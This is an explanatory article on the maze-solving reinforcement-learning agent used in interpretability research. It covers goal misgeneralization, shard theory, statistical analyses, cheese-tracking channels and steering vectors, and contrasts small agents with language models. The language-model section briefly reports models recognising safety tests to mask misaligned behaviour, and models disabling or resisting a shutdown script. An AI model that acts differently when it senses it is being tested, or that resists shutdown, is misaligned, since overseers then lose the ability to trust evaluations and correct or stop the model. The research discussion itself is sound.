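# Small reinforcement-learning agents or frontier language models as subjects for interpretability: the maze-solving network study

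## The maze network and the two views on choosing such a subject

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters, and the result can work very well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability researchers look for parts of the trained network that carry recognisable information, then alter those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

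Interpretability researchers can study a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI coding tools, or a much smaller network. In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and several colleagues chose a small network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They found signals inside the network that track the cheese's location, and they could often send the mouse somewhere else by editing those signals. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such a small network, given that most worries about AI concern far larger systems.

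A policy network controls the mouse. It takes in what the agent observes (here, a picture of the maze) and gives a probability for each action. One run of the network from picture to probabilities is called a forward pass. During a forward pass, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its activations, layer by layer. Because this network processes images, the activations in a layer form a stack of grids called channels. The layer that Turner's team studied most closely is about halfway through the network and has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations.

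### The network and its training

The team studied a network that Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues had already trained for their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), following an idea of Evan Hubinger's. An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. For example, a delivery robot has misgeneralized its goal if it walks smoothly to the wrong office in an unfamiliar building, whereas it has lost its competence if it falls over. Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralization might be the more dangerous failure, because the agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

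They also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the agent follows in the new situation. Under the first, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward R, so its probability is an average over possible rewards: P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R). Under the second, it comes from a "device" d, a rule for acting that optimises nothing: P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average, P_agent exceeds P_device. In a small grid world where the researchers could compute both sums, a simulated policy that kept walking to the goal's old location counted as an agent with probability 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered, the probability was 0.07. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the mazes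 the researchers relied on watching where the mouse goes.

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, the standard building blocks of image-processing networks. It has no memory, and at each step it receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses one of five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). Langosco and colleagues trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes and took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode.

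There were 15 such networks, and they differed in where the cheese could be during training. For network n, the cheese was always in the top-right n by n squares of the maze. Turner's team mainly studied the network with n = 5.

This agent reliably reached the cheese in training. When the cheese is placed outside its training positions, the mouse goes to it in some mazes, passes it by and heads for the top-right corner in others, and reaches neither in a few. Distances within the maze partly predict which of these happens.

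### What the team wanted from it

Turner wanted to test shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope first proposed to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, sets out this original version. When a friend smiles, the smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the thought of telling a joke. Enough repetition leaves behind a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. For a mouse that always found its reward near one corner, the theory suggests that training would leave several pulls, perhaps one towards cheese and one towards the corner, with strengths that depend on the maze.

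Before releasing any results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to put probabilities on three outcomes: a single objective that the network plans toward, several goals that different contexts activate, or something weirder than either. Turner also promised to publish the results, whatever they were. This was good practice, but the team was testing its own theory on a network it had picked because it looked interesting.

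Nearly all the results appear in two write-ups titled *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The first is a blog post from March 2023 by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), who include Mini, Monte MacDiarmid and David Udell. The second is a paper from October 2023 by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023). The paper adds Mrinank Sharma, who drafted most of the text, and Austin Meek as authors, and drops Udell. Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, is listed last. The post and the paper use different samples of mazes, and their numbers do not always match.

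### The case for a small agent

Mini and colleagues say they chose this network because it misgeneralizes and is large enough to be hard for people to understand. The maze is also easy to picture, so anyone can read the agent's behaviour as a trade-off between places.

Misgeneralization is useful here because it lets researchers distinguish two goals that coincided during training. When the cheese is in the top-right corner, an agent seeking the cheese and an agent seeking the corner behave almost identically, so observing them can't tell them apart. Moving the cheese creates a clear test of which goal the agent pursues in any maze where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The team calls the point where they diverge the decision square. An equally clear test is much harder to design for a language model, where researchers may not know what the rival goal would be.

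Another advantage of the visible world is that one can survey the agent's behaviour completely, at least within a single maze. Mazes in this game range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. The largest have 13 × 13 = 169 cells on a regular lattice, with a wall or a passage between neighbours. The algorithm that generates the mazes leaves no loops, so exactly one shortest route connects any two open squares. This makes the maze a tree, and a tree that joins 169 cells has 168 passages, so the largest mazes have 169 + 168 = 337 open squares.

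The network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current picture. One forward pass with the mouse on a given square therefore shows everything about what the agent would do there. The maze has 337 open squares, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so 336 passes show the whole policy for one position of the cheese. Repeating this with the cheese on each open square takes 337 × 336 = 113,232 passes, a tiny amount of computation compared with 200 million training steps. A language model cannot be surveyed this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces already allows 125 trillion prompts of just three pieces. Even for the maze network, there are far too many maze layouts to test them all, so the team had to sample layouts to make claims about mazes in general.

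Ulisse Mini turned the survey into a picture that the team calls a vector field. Each open square has an arrow. Its horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Suppose the network gives 0.60 to right, 0.10 to left, 0.25 to up and 0.05 to down. The arrow is then (0.50, 0.20), pointing right and slightly up. The arrows lose some information, since a mouse that stays put and one equally likely to move left or right both get an arrow of length zero. Turner and colleagues still found them good enough for judging behaviour by eye, and much better than watching single runs, in which many moves are random. They write that the picture quickly corrected mistaken ideas they had about the mouse. It also makes the effect of any change to the network easy to see, because one can subtract the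 arrows before the change from the arrows after it.

Mini also built an editor for moving the maze's walls and cheese by hand, and Turner connected it to a display of the activations that updated with every change. While looking through channels on this display, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive activations wherever the cheese was. This observation led to the activation edits for which the study became known. Such a discovery needs a subject in which a person can change one thing and see at a glance which activations change.

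Others defend small subjects on more general grounds. The forum essay *The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* responds to repeated requests for proof that a result on a small model will apply to language models. It points out that Mendel started with peas because their traits could be isolated and counted, and that cancer researchers work with mice although many treatments that cure mice fail in people. On this view, a young science can use small networks to learn what an explanation of a network looks like, then ask which principles still hold in larger ones. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from today's models, so knowledge that also applies to future systems is more valuable. He adds that researchers can foresee a method's failure only if they understand why it works. Gao expects rigorous work on small models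 to reveal recurring patterns that make the next larger models easier to understand.

The essay's examples are networks that compute Boolean formulas or modular arithmetic, where researchers know the right answer in advance, and Gao's are small language models trained to have unusually few connections. The maze network is a less tidy subject. Researchers can trace its behaviour exhaustively within a maze, but nobody knows what algorithm it uses to find its way, and its 3.5 million parameters are too many to read through. Researchers keep choosing agents of this sort. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, for example, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to find out how it plans.

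### The case for going straight to language models

The best-known statement of the opposite view comes from Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025), they announced that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They advise researchers who want to explore to begin in a "robustly useful setting", and they don't count toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small as one. They argue that these models are so far from the leading ones that researchers can easily end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise". They don't discuss the maze agent, but it is further from a leading model than GPT-2 Small is.

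The simplest reason for this view is that language models are the systems people are deploying and the ones that might do harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called understanding how such models work "a task of overriding importance". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that real examples of the expected safety problems were starting to appear in these models, and that interpretability researchers should do "model biology" on the examples and report whether to worry.

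The DeepMind team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests, a problem that would not have come up with the maze-solving network. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector (a difference between the activations of two forward passes) representing this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might itself have induced bad behaviour, though they doubt it.

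The two kinds of system also differ in architecture and training. The maze network, as Turner and colleagues note, passes information only between neighbouring squares until the very end of the forward pass, so its channels stay lined up with the map of the maze. That is why Grietzer could spot the cheese in one channel by eye. Language models use attention, which lets each position in a text draw on any earlier one, and their activations have no such map. The mouse learned from scratch, from one reward in one game, whereas a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text and only then goes through reinforcement learning.

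Language also allows cheaper methods. Nanda's team looked into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the reasoning that the model had written out and guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. A maze agent writes nothing down, so practice on one does not teach researchers when reading is enough. (The explanation did not cover everything. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.)

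A method may also work well on a simple subject and disappoint on a complicated one. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into components that people can hopefully read, caused great excitement in 2023 after Anthropic tried them on a single-layer language model. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on them. The team's prediction that classifiers built from these components would cope better with unfamiliar data proved mostly false, although the tool remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team mostly blames its use of the wrong metrics to measure progress, so the case doesn't clearly show that size was the problem.

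Nanda and colleagues answer Gao's worry about the future by arguing that if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble current language models. They concede that undirected basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue with it, but their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They would also welcome models built to show one specific safety-relevant property. The maze agent arguably qualifies, because Langosco and colleagues trained it to show goal misgeneralization.

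The value of studying this mouse depends a good deal on what the study found. One question is whether the agent has several goals or only a muddled habit from training with cheese in a single corner. Another is whether the edits changed what the agent pursues or only where it perceives cheese, because an edit to perception would teach us little about how to find and change a goal in a larger system. The last is whether the findings hold for other agents and for language models, which is where the two views disagree most.

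## Does the agent have several goals, or was its training too narrow?

The mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the team takes this as a sign that it has several goals, each active in different circumstances. But a mouse that chose at random at every decision square would also sometimes reach the cheese and sometimes the corner. The team therefore had to show that features of the maze predict where the mouse goes.

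### What predicts the mouse's choice

Grietzer, who did the statistics, drew 10,000 mazes at random and recorded one run of the mouse through each. Mini and colleagues discarded mazes with no decision square, since the mouse has no choice to make in them, and mazes with the cheese inside the 5 by 5 training region. This left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

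The team tried eleven measurements of each maze, mostly distances between landmarks, in a straight line or in steps along the corridors. Three of them held up in later checks:

- a, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- b, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- c, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of such measurements into a probability. Here the sum is z = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c, and the probability that the mouse gets the cheese is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). All three weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when the distances are greater. The formula predicts the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. No formula could be right every time, because the mouse picks its moves at random from the network's probabilities.

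The team must have rescaled the distances, because with raw counts of squares the formula would give the mouse almost no chance of reaching the cheese in most mazes. If they used the usual scale, where zero is the average and one unit is a standard deviation, the mouse has a 79% chance in an average maze. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner cuts this to 49%.

Of the three, c is the most interesting for shard theory. Suppose an agent wants only the cheese, which gives a reward of 10, and discounts that reward by 1% for each step of delay. Cheese eight steps away is worth 10 × 0.99^8 ≈ 9.2, whether it lies at the end of a straight corridor or just behind a wall. Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to this agent, especially as it sees the whole maze at once. That distance could matter to an agent with a cheese shard that becomes active when cheese looks close.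 Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, and the paper concludes that being visually close to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it.

### How well the regression holds up

The fourth factor in the first regression, in the post by Turner and colleagues, was the distance between the decision square and the corner region. Its coefficient had the opposite sign from what the team expected, so the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when that distance was greater. Dan Braun warned in a comment that when predictors are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can mislead.

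The worry applies to b and c as well. Cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line (the correlation is 0.886), so few mazes help separate the effects of the two distances. The standard measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, the ratio of an estimated coefficient's variance to what it would be without the correlation. For two correlated predictors it equals 1/(1 − r²), which is about 4.65 here. Statisticians often treat a value above 4 as a warning. The factor for the distance from cheese to corner is only 1.05.

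Grietzer and Turner responded by repeating the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and 200 random subsets of the variables, to see which coefficients changed sign. Those for b and c never did across the subsets. Turner's reply to Braun mentions a few changes for a, whereas the paper reports none. The fourth factor turned out to be an artifact, as the team had suspected. (The paper prints the coefficient for c in one larger regression as +0.523, where the earlier online analysis has −0.523. A plus sign would contradict the paper's own account, so it is probably a misprint.)

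The team also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. This is better evidence for the effect of path length than any regression. Similar edits for c were harder to make and gave mixed results.

Mini and colleagues also dropped each distance in turn and ran the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, with about 550 mazes for each.

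| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it | Range across 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: cheese to corner, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| b: decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 81.9% | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| c: decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% | −0.745 to +0.150 |

The evidence for c is weak. Dropping it loses 0.7 percentage points here and nothing in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Its coefficient is exactly zero in three of the networks and positive in another. Turner said in April 2023 that the original post should not have made this effect a headline result, but the paper still featured it prominently in October, with more caution in the appendix.

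There is much stronger evidence that the distance from the cheese to the corner matters. Turner and colleagues show one maze where the mouse detours four squares to collect cheese near the corner, and another where it won't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner. So the agent's behaviour does depend on context, but the best evidence for this is the effect of distance, not the effect Turner had singled out in advance.

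### Several goals or one complicated goal

An agent with one fixed objective can also behave differently in different mazes. Grietzer and Turner sketched an objective that might produce both of the strong effects. Suppose the agent gains value on every turn for being close to the corner, gains a constant amount for sharing a square with the cheese, discounts future value, and plans as if reaching the cheese did not end the game. It would pick up cheese near the corner, where a detour loses little value, and ignore cheese that is far away. They doubted that such a model would match the data in detail, but they had not fitted one and said the idea deserved a fair test.

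The team also pointed out that behaviour at decision squares cannot settle the question. If the agent's priorities changed as it moved through a single maze, that would count against a fixed objective, and detecting such a change requires looking at many squares. The vector fields make this possible, though the team only weakly suspected that such changes occur. The fields did show that "cheese" and "corner" are too simple as a list of goals, because in some mazes the mouse settles well below the corner region.

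Turner also argued that because the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 region during training, going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward. If training selected whichever goal earned the most reward, this network should have learned to go to the cheese every time. (A network trained with the cheese always in the very corner did learn to go there, which earned the full reward.) Turner concluded that the result refutes the most confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for reward-maximising goals.

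Turner attacked a view that implies a network that memorised its training data would nearly always win. A commenter replied, "Does anyone do this?", and said they had never really seen anyone predict that. The reply seems fair. Turner's argument also leaves out a rule that would earn nearly all of the training reward: head for the corner region, and go to the cheese once it is close. In unfamiliar mazes, this rule would produce roughly what the mouse does. The rule could be described as two goals or as one goal with two stages, and the behaviour alone gives little reason to prefer either description.

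### What people predicted beforehand

Some readers predicted nearly this rule before they saw the results. In a comment on TurnTrout's prediction post, one guessed that the mouse would generally go right and would navigate to the cheese when it was within about five squares, though this reader had talked with the team and said they were slightly spoiled. Another expected the network to have a hard-coded habit of going up and to the right. That reader put a 90% probability on the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner having an effect, and 70% on its straight-line distance from the decision square having one. If someone can predict the main result by assuming a simple habit, the result is weak evidence for shard theory over that habit.

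Readers disagreed much more about the network's inner workings. One put 80% on the network having a single objective, rather than several contextual goals or something weirder. Another put 0.5% on a single objective and 99% on something weirder, and wrote that the probability of several goals depended on the definition. Some questions were about what the team "will conclude", and the second reader answered two of them with "conclude what you want%". Such questions are a poor test of a theory when its supporters draw the conclusion.

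The team members wrote down their predictions as they went, to guard against hindsight bias. This is useful even when the predictions are wrong. Before the study came out, for example, Turner put 60% on being able to change a language model's values quickly with steering vectors. He lowered the figure to 35% on 4 March 2023, after several other vectors had failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% five days later because of new results and related work. Without a record, he could easily have remembered being confident throughout.

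But the public invitation went up after the first phase of experiments had ended, and Turner later explained that some of its questions were meant to disguise what the team had found. Turner also forgot to record a prediction before the first attempt to redirect the mouse through a cheese-tracking channel, the study's best-known result. A commenter suggested that researchers write down what they expect if an assumption holds and what they expect if it fails. Otherwise they can explain away a wrong prediction and keep their preferred assumption.

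### Votes inside the network

In July 2023 a participant in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looked for the source of the misgeneralization in the same network by comparing its activations on two mazes that differed by one wall. The path to the cheese led up in one maze and right in the other. Activations in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer differed a lot between the two, and were high when the mouse needed to go up.

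In large mazes with the cheese in the training region, a summed activation above 30 meant the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the high-activation cases, though this was usually the wrong way. The channel became less reliable as the cheese moved further from the corner. Channel 73 behaved almost identically for "right".

To test whether channel 121 helped cause the mistakes, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, where going up too often leads the mouse away from the cheese. The original network found the cheese in 40% of runs, and changing the channel's activations raised this to 52%. Chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point gap in samples this large. The mouse still failed almost half the time after the edit, so the channel is only part of the explanation.

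The researcher suggested that many components each push for a particular move and that the last layers add up the pushes. The network converts the final totals into probabilities exponentially, so if "up" has a total of 2 and "right" a total of 1, the mouse is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to go up as right. Some components respond to the direction of the cheese and sometimes to the direction of the corner, and the mouse usually moves in whichever direction has the larger total. Removing one component changes the result only when the totals are close. In one maze, switching off the 16 channels that seemed most important altered many of the arrows, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

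A commenter noticed that this was basically shard theory's picture of several influences combining into a decision, and the researcher agreed. The researcher had not been thinking of the theory, so the match counts in its favour. However, channel 121 pushes for "up" both when that leads towards the cheese and when it leads towards the corner. It looks more like a direction signal that became unreliable outside the training region than like part of a separate corner goal. The researcher guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about the cheese, and that training stopped once it succeeded every time, while the old habit was still partly in place.

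### Whether better training would leave only the cheese

If the agent's tendency to head for the corner is a leftover of this kind, a better learner or more varied training might remove it. A critic argued this in a comment on the team's statistical follow-up. The critic thought the network was too weak to show how smarter agents make decisions, and expected "a cheese-finder" to become the simpler and more accurate description as performance improved.

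Turner answered that the network was strong enough for its task. Langosco's team had found that even a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer learned to get the cheese every time. Mini had retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Another commenter thought the task's simplicity was a better reason for caution than the network's size.

The critic then proposed testing DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a model of its environment, and gave even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner would have been "somewhat surprised" by that. Both thought a rate above 99% was unlikely, and the critic put the chance at 20%, so they disagreed more about how to interpret the result than about the likely result itself. Nobody appears to have published a run of DreamerV3 on this task.

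The critic also predicted that even slightly more varied training would produce a pure cheese-finder. The existing networks partly support this. The two trained with the cheese in the top-right 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 corner region, while those with larger training regions did. The critic guessed that the 15 by 15 agent would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, and Turner, who had seen the original results, called this a nice prediction. Turner had pointed out that even this agent sometimes goes to the corner, but later remembered only a few videos in which it missed the cheese, probably by going up and right. Turner expected many slight changes to training to make no difference, but thought that scattering the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

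Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) have since come closest to testing this, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They used PPO to train similar networks in a simpler grid maze, where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The agents kept misgeneralizing until that share reached about 10%. Langosco's team had found that 2% was enough in a different game, CoinRun.

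Adding a few mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not stop an agent from learning to always go to the corner. Scale the reward so that the best possible result in any maze is 1, and let α be the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by having an adversary pick out mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result, and an α of 1% was then enough. The critic was right that moderately varied training removes most of the problem, but slight variation may not, as Turner argued.

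Narrow training and several goals are compatible explanations, though, since narrow training could give an agent several goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this happens. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs, many of which included objects it had never seen in training.

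They asked whether one score per object could describe an agent's choices, with the probability of choosing A over B given by 1/(1 + e^(−(score A − score B))). This condition is demanding because if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. The scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, which fits a description with a single objective. But the preferences also reflected the whole training history. After training on a second object, agents still valued features of the first, even when the second lacked them, much as the ARENA researcher had guessed about the corner.

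The scores average over many mazes, so they would not show the kind of dependence on distance that Grietzer measured. An agent could rank objects consistently overall and still pass up its favourite object whenever that object was far away. The safest description of the maze network is that training left it with a strong pull up and to the right, and a pull towards cheese that weakens away from the corner. Whether these pulls count as two goals is partly a matter of definition. The question would matter more if someone could change one pull without changing the other.

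## Did the edits change the agent's goal or what it sees?

The team found ways to change the mouse's pull toward either the cheese or the corner while largely leaving the other alone. By editing activations about halfway through the network, they made the mouse walk past cheese it would normally have collected, head for squares with no cheese on them, or go further into the corner. They describe these edits as changing the network's goals, but some of the edits may instead have changed what the mouse sees. It would also walk past cheese it couldn't see, and it may well go to an empty square if it saw cheese there.

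### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

All the edits were in the 128-channel layer that the team studied most closely. After Grietzer spotted channel 55, he and Turner moved the cheese around and inspected the other channels by eye. They found eleven cheese-tracking channels, whose positive activations follow the cheese. Channel 55's activations are usually about 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to cheese and otherwise behaved as before.

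The network might use these channels for more than locating the cheese, so the team tested them by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze with different walls and stored the activations of the eleven channels. Then they ran it on the original maze, replacing those channels' activations with the stored ones. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

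Mini and colleagues did this for 200 mazes. The most probable action at a decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect this choice mostly through the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests they carry something else too.

The result looks much less impressive on another measure, the change in action probabilities averaged over every open square, which the team calculated for 30 mazes. The team also repeated the test with eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

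| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

On this measure, replacing the cheese-tracking channels had 70% of its full effect even when the cheese stayed in the same place. The results were a bit weaker than Turner would have expected if the channels carried only the cheese's location. The team suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, which would raise both figures in the top row. They also pointed out that many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares.

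The worry about averages is justified. In a maze without loops, the first step towards the cheese differs from the first step towards the corner only on the route between the two. On every other square, the mouse would make the same move for either goal, so those squares dilute the average.

In individual mazes, when the team copied activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that cheese's location. When the cheese in the source maze was far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored its location and went to the corner. The mouse responds to real cheese in much the same way, which suggests that resampling changed where the network locates the cheese but not how it responds to cheese.

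### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Turner suspected that moving the positive activations in channel 55 would move the mouse. To test this, the team set a single activation in that channel to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and completed the forward pass as normal. They chose +5.5 after trying various values on one maze. The mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze, even when that meant ignoring the real cheese.

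This retargeting doesn't work everywhere, and targets in the upper right are the easiest. When a reader asked about the other corners, Turner gave an off-the-cuff estimate that editing about eleven activations would succeed 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

The paper measures retargeting with a score called normalized path probability. Take the direct path from the start to the target, multiply the probabilities of the t moves it requires, and take the t-th root:

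P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path. If a path needs two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36 = 0.6. Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring lower just because they take more moves to reach.

Mini and colleagues removed the real cheese from their 13 by 13 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. The average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

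These scores reflect the probability of each step along a path, not how often the mouse reaches the end. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow a direct ten-step path without a wrong move about 2.6% of the time (0.695^10). At 0.647, it would do so about 1.3% of the time, so a small difference in score doubles the chance. The scores also don't count runs in which the mouse pauses or doubles back and still arrives.

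On the other hand, the score penalizes wrong turns only lightly. Suppose nine of the ten moves have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth, at a junction, has a probability of 0.01. The mouse almost never takes the correct turn, but the score is 0.60.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network probably has other mechanisms for finding cheese outside the eleven channels. That seems likely, though raising one activation per channel only crudely imitates what real cheese produces, which may explain part of the gap. Edits were less effective for targets farther from the route between the start and the corner, but they raised the average score at every distance.

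### The cheese vector

The team's first successful edit was a steering vector that changes all 32,768 activations at once. Write A(maze, cheese, mouse) for the layer's activations, given the maze's walls and the positions of the cheese and the mouse. The cheese vector is then

v = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

In the team's toy example, a network has only two activations, which are (1, 3) with the cheese present and (0, 2) without it, so v = (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). The team subtracts v from the activations during every later forward pass in that maze.

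At the start square, subtracting v has the same effect as removing the cheese: (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), which are exactly the activations without cheese. But the team computes v once, with the mouse at the start, and subtracts it wherever the mouse goes. Suppose the activations on another square are (0, 0) with cheese and would be (−1, 0) without it. Subtracting v gives (−1, −1), which matches neither set of activations.

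Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went towards the corner instead. Random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so the vector's effect wasn't general disruption. Adding the vector did almost nothing. This counted against the team's first guess, that the vector represented an overall motivation to get cheese, because adding it should then have increased cheese-seeking.

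Grietzer suggested that subtracting v stops the network from seeing cheese at one location. Adding v then signals cheese that the network already sees, which need not change anything. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in roughly the same place. In the team's tests, a vector could transfer between mazes with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

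The team also compared subtracting the vector with taking the cheese out of the maze. The mouse behaved identically in two of the mazes they show but not in a third, so they call hiding the cheese an important approximation of what the subtraction does, but "not the whole story".

Maze size may explain the exception. It was a 5 by 5 maze, where the mouse is never far from the cheese, while the two matching mazes were much larger. Up to this layer, the network passes information only between neighbouring areas, so the mouse's position has little effect on the activations around distant cheese. When the cheese is far away, subtracting v is therefore nearly the same as deleting the cheese.

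### The top-right vector

A sceptical teammate told Turner that if such vectors were easy to find, the maze network should contain more than one. Turner describes the second in *Maze-solving agents* (2023). Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when it has an open path to the very corner of the picture. Turner therefore took a maze, opened such a path, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one, with the mouse at the start in both. (The paper's main formula has the terms the other way round, but its appendix agrees with Turner's post.)

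Adding this vector drew the mouse into the extreme corner in several mazes where it had stopped short. Adding half the vector had a weaker effect. The mouse still behaved fairly sensibly with ten times the vector, but twenty times ruined its behaviour. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Turner and his colleagues were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere with each other, since nobody had trained the network to cope with either.

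Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and Turner wrote "I wish I knew why". Adding the cheese vector also did almost nothing, which was just as puzzling. One commenter proposed a perceptual explanation, that adding the top-right vector creates the illusion of a path to the corner, while subtracting it removes a path the network hadn't detected anyway. Another replied that the network probably uses such a path to compute how attractive the top right is. If the vector captured that attraction, subtracting it should have an effect even in a maze with no path. The failure of subtraction therefore favours the perceptual explanation, but only weakly, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear and could produce the asymmetry in other ways. The asymmetry also isn't universal, since adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze for a sister network.

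The top-right vector from a 3 by 3 maze apparently carried a location in the picture. When Turner added it in a much larger maze, the mouse went to the centre. The game puts small mazes in the middle of the picture and surrounds them with walls, so the top-right corner of a 3 by 3 maze is near the centre of the picture. Other evidence might suggest a general attraction to the corner. The top-right vector transfers between mazes more widely than the cheese vector does, and in one transfer the mouse seemed to be drawn up and then right.

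### Belief or motivation

The central objection came from a commenter on the March post by Mini and colleagues. The team had called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The commenter thought the channel was at least as likely to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what should change when someone moves the cheese.

Grietzer answered that the channels seem to feed different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but the effect of editing channel 42 seemed confined to certain parts of the maze. Mini also had evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. This is the best argument for the motivational reading, but it depends on the part of the network that the team understood least. The team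 wrote that they didn't yet "deeply understand how any of these channels are used".

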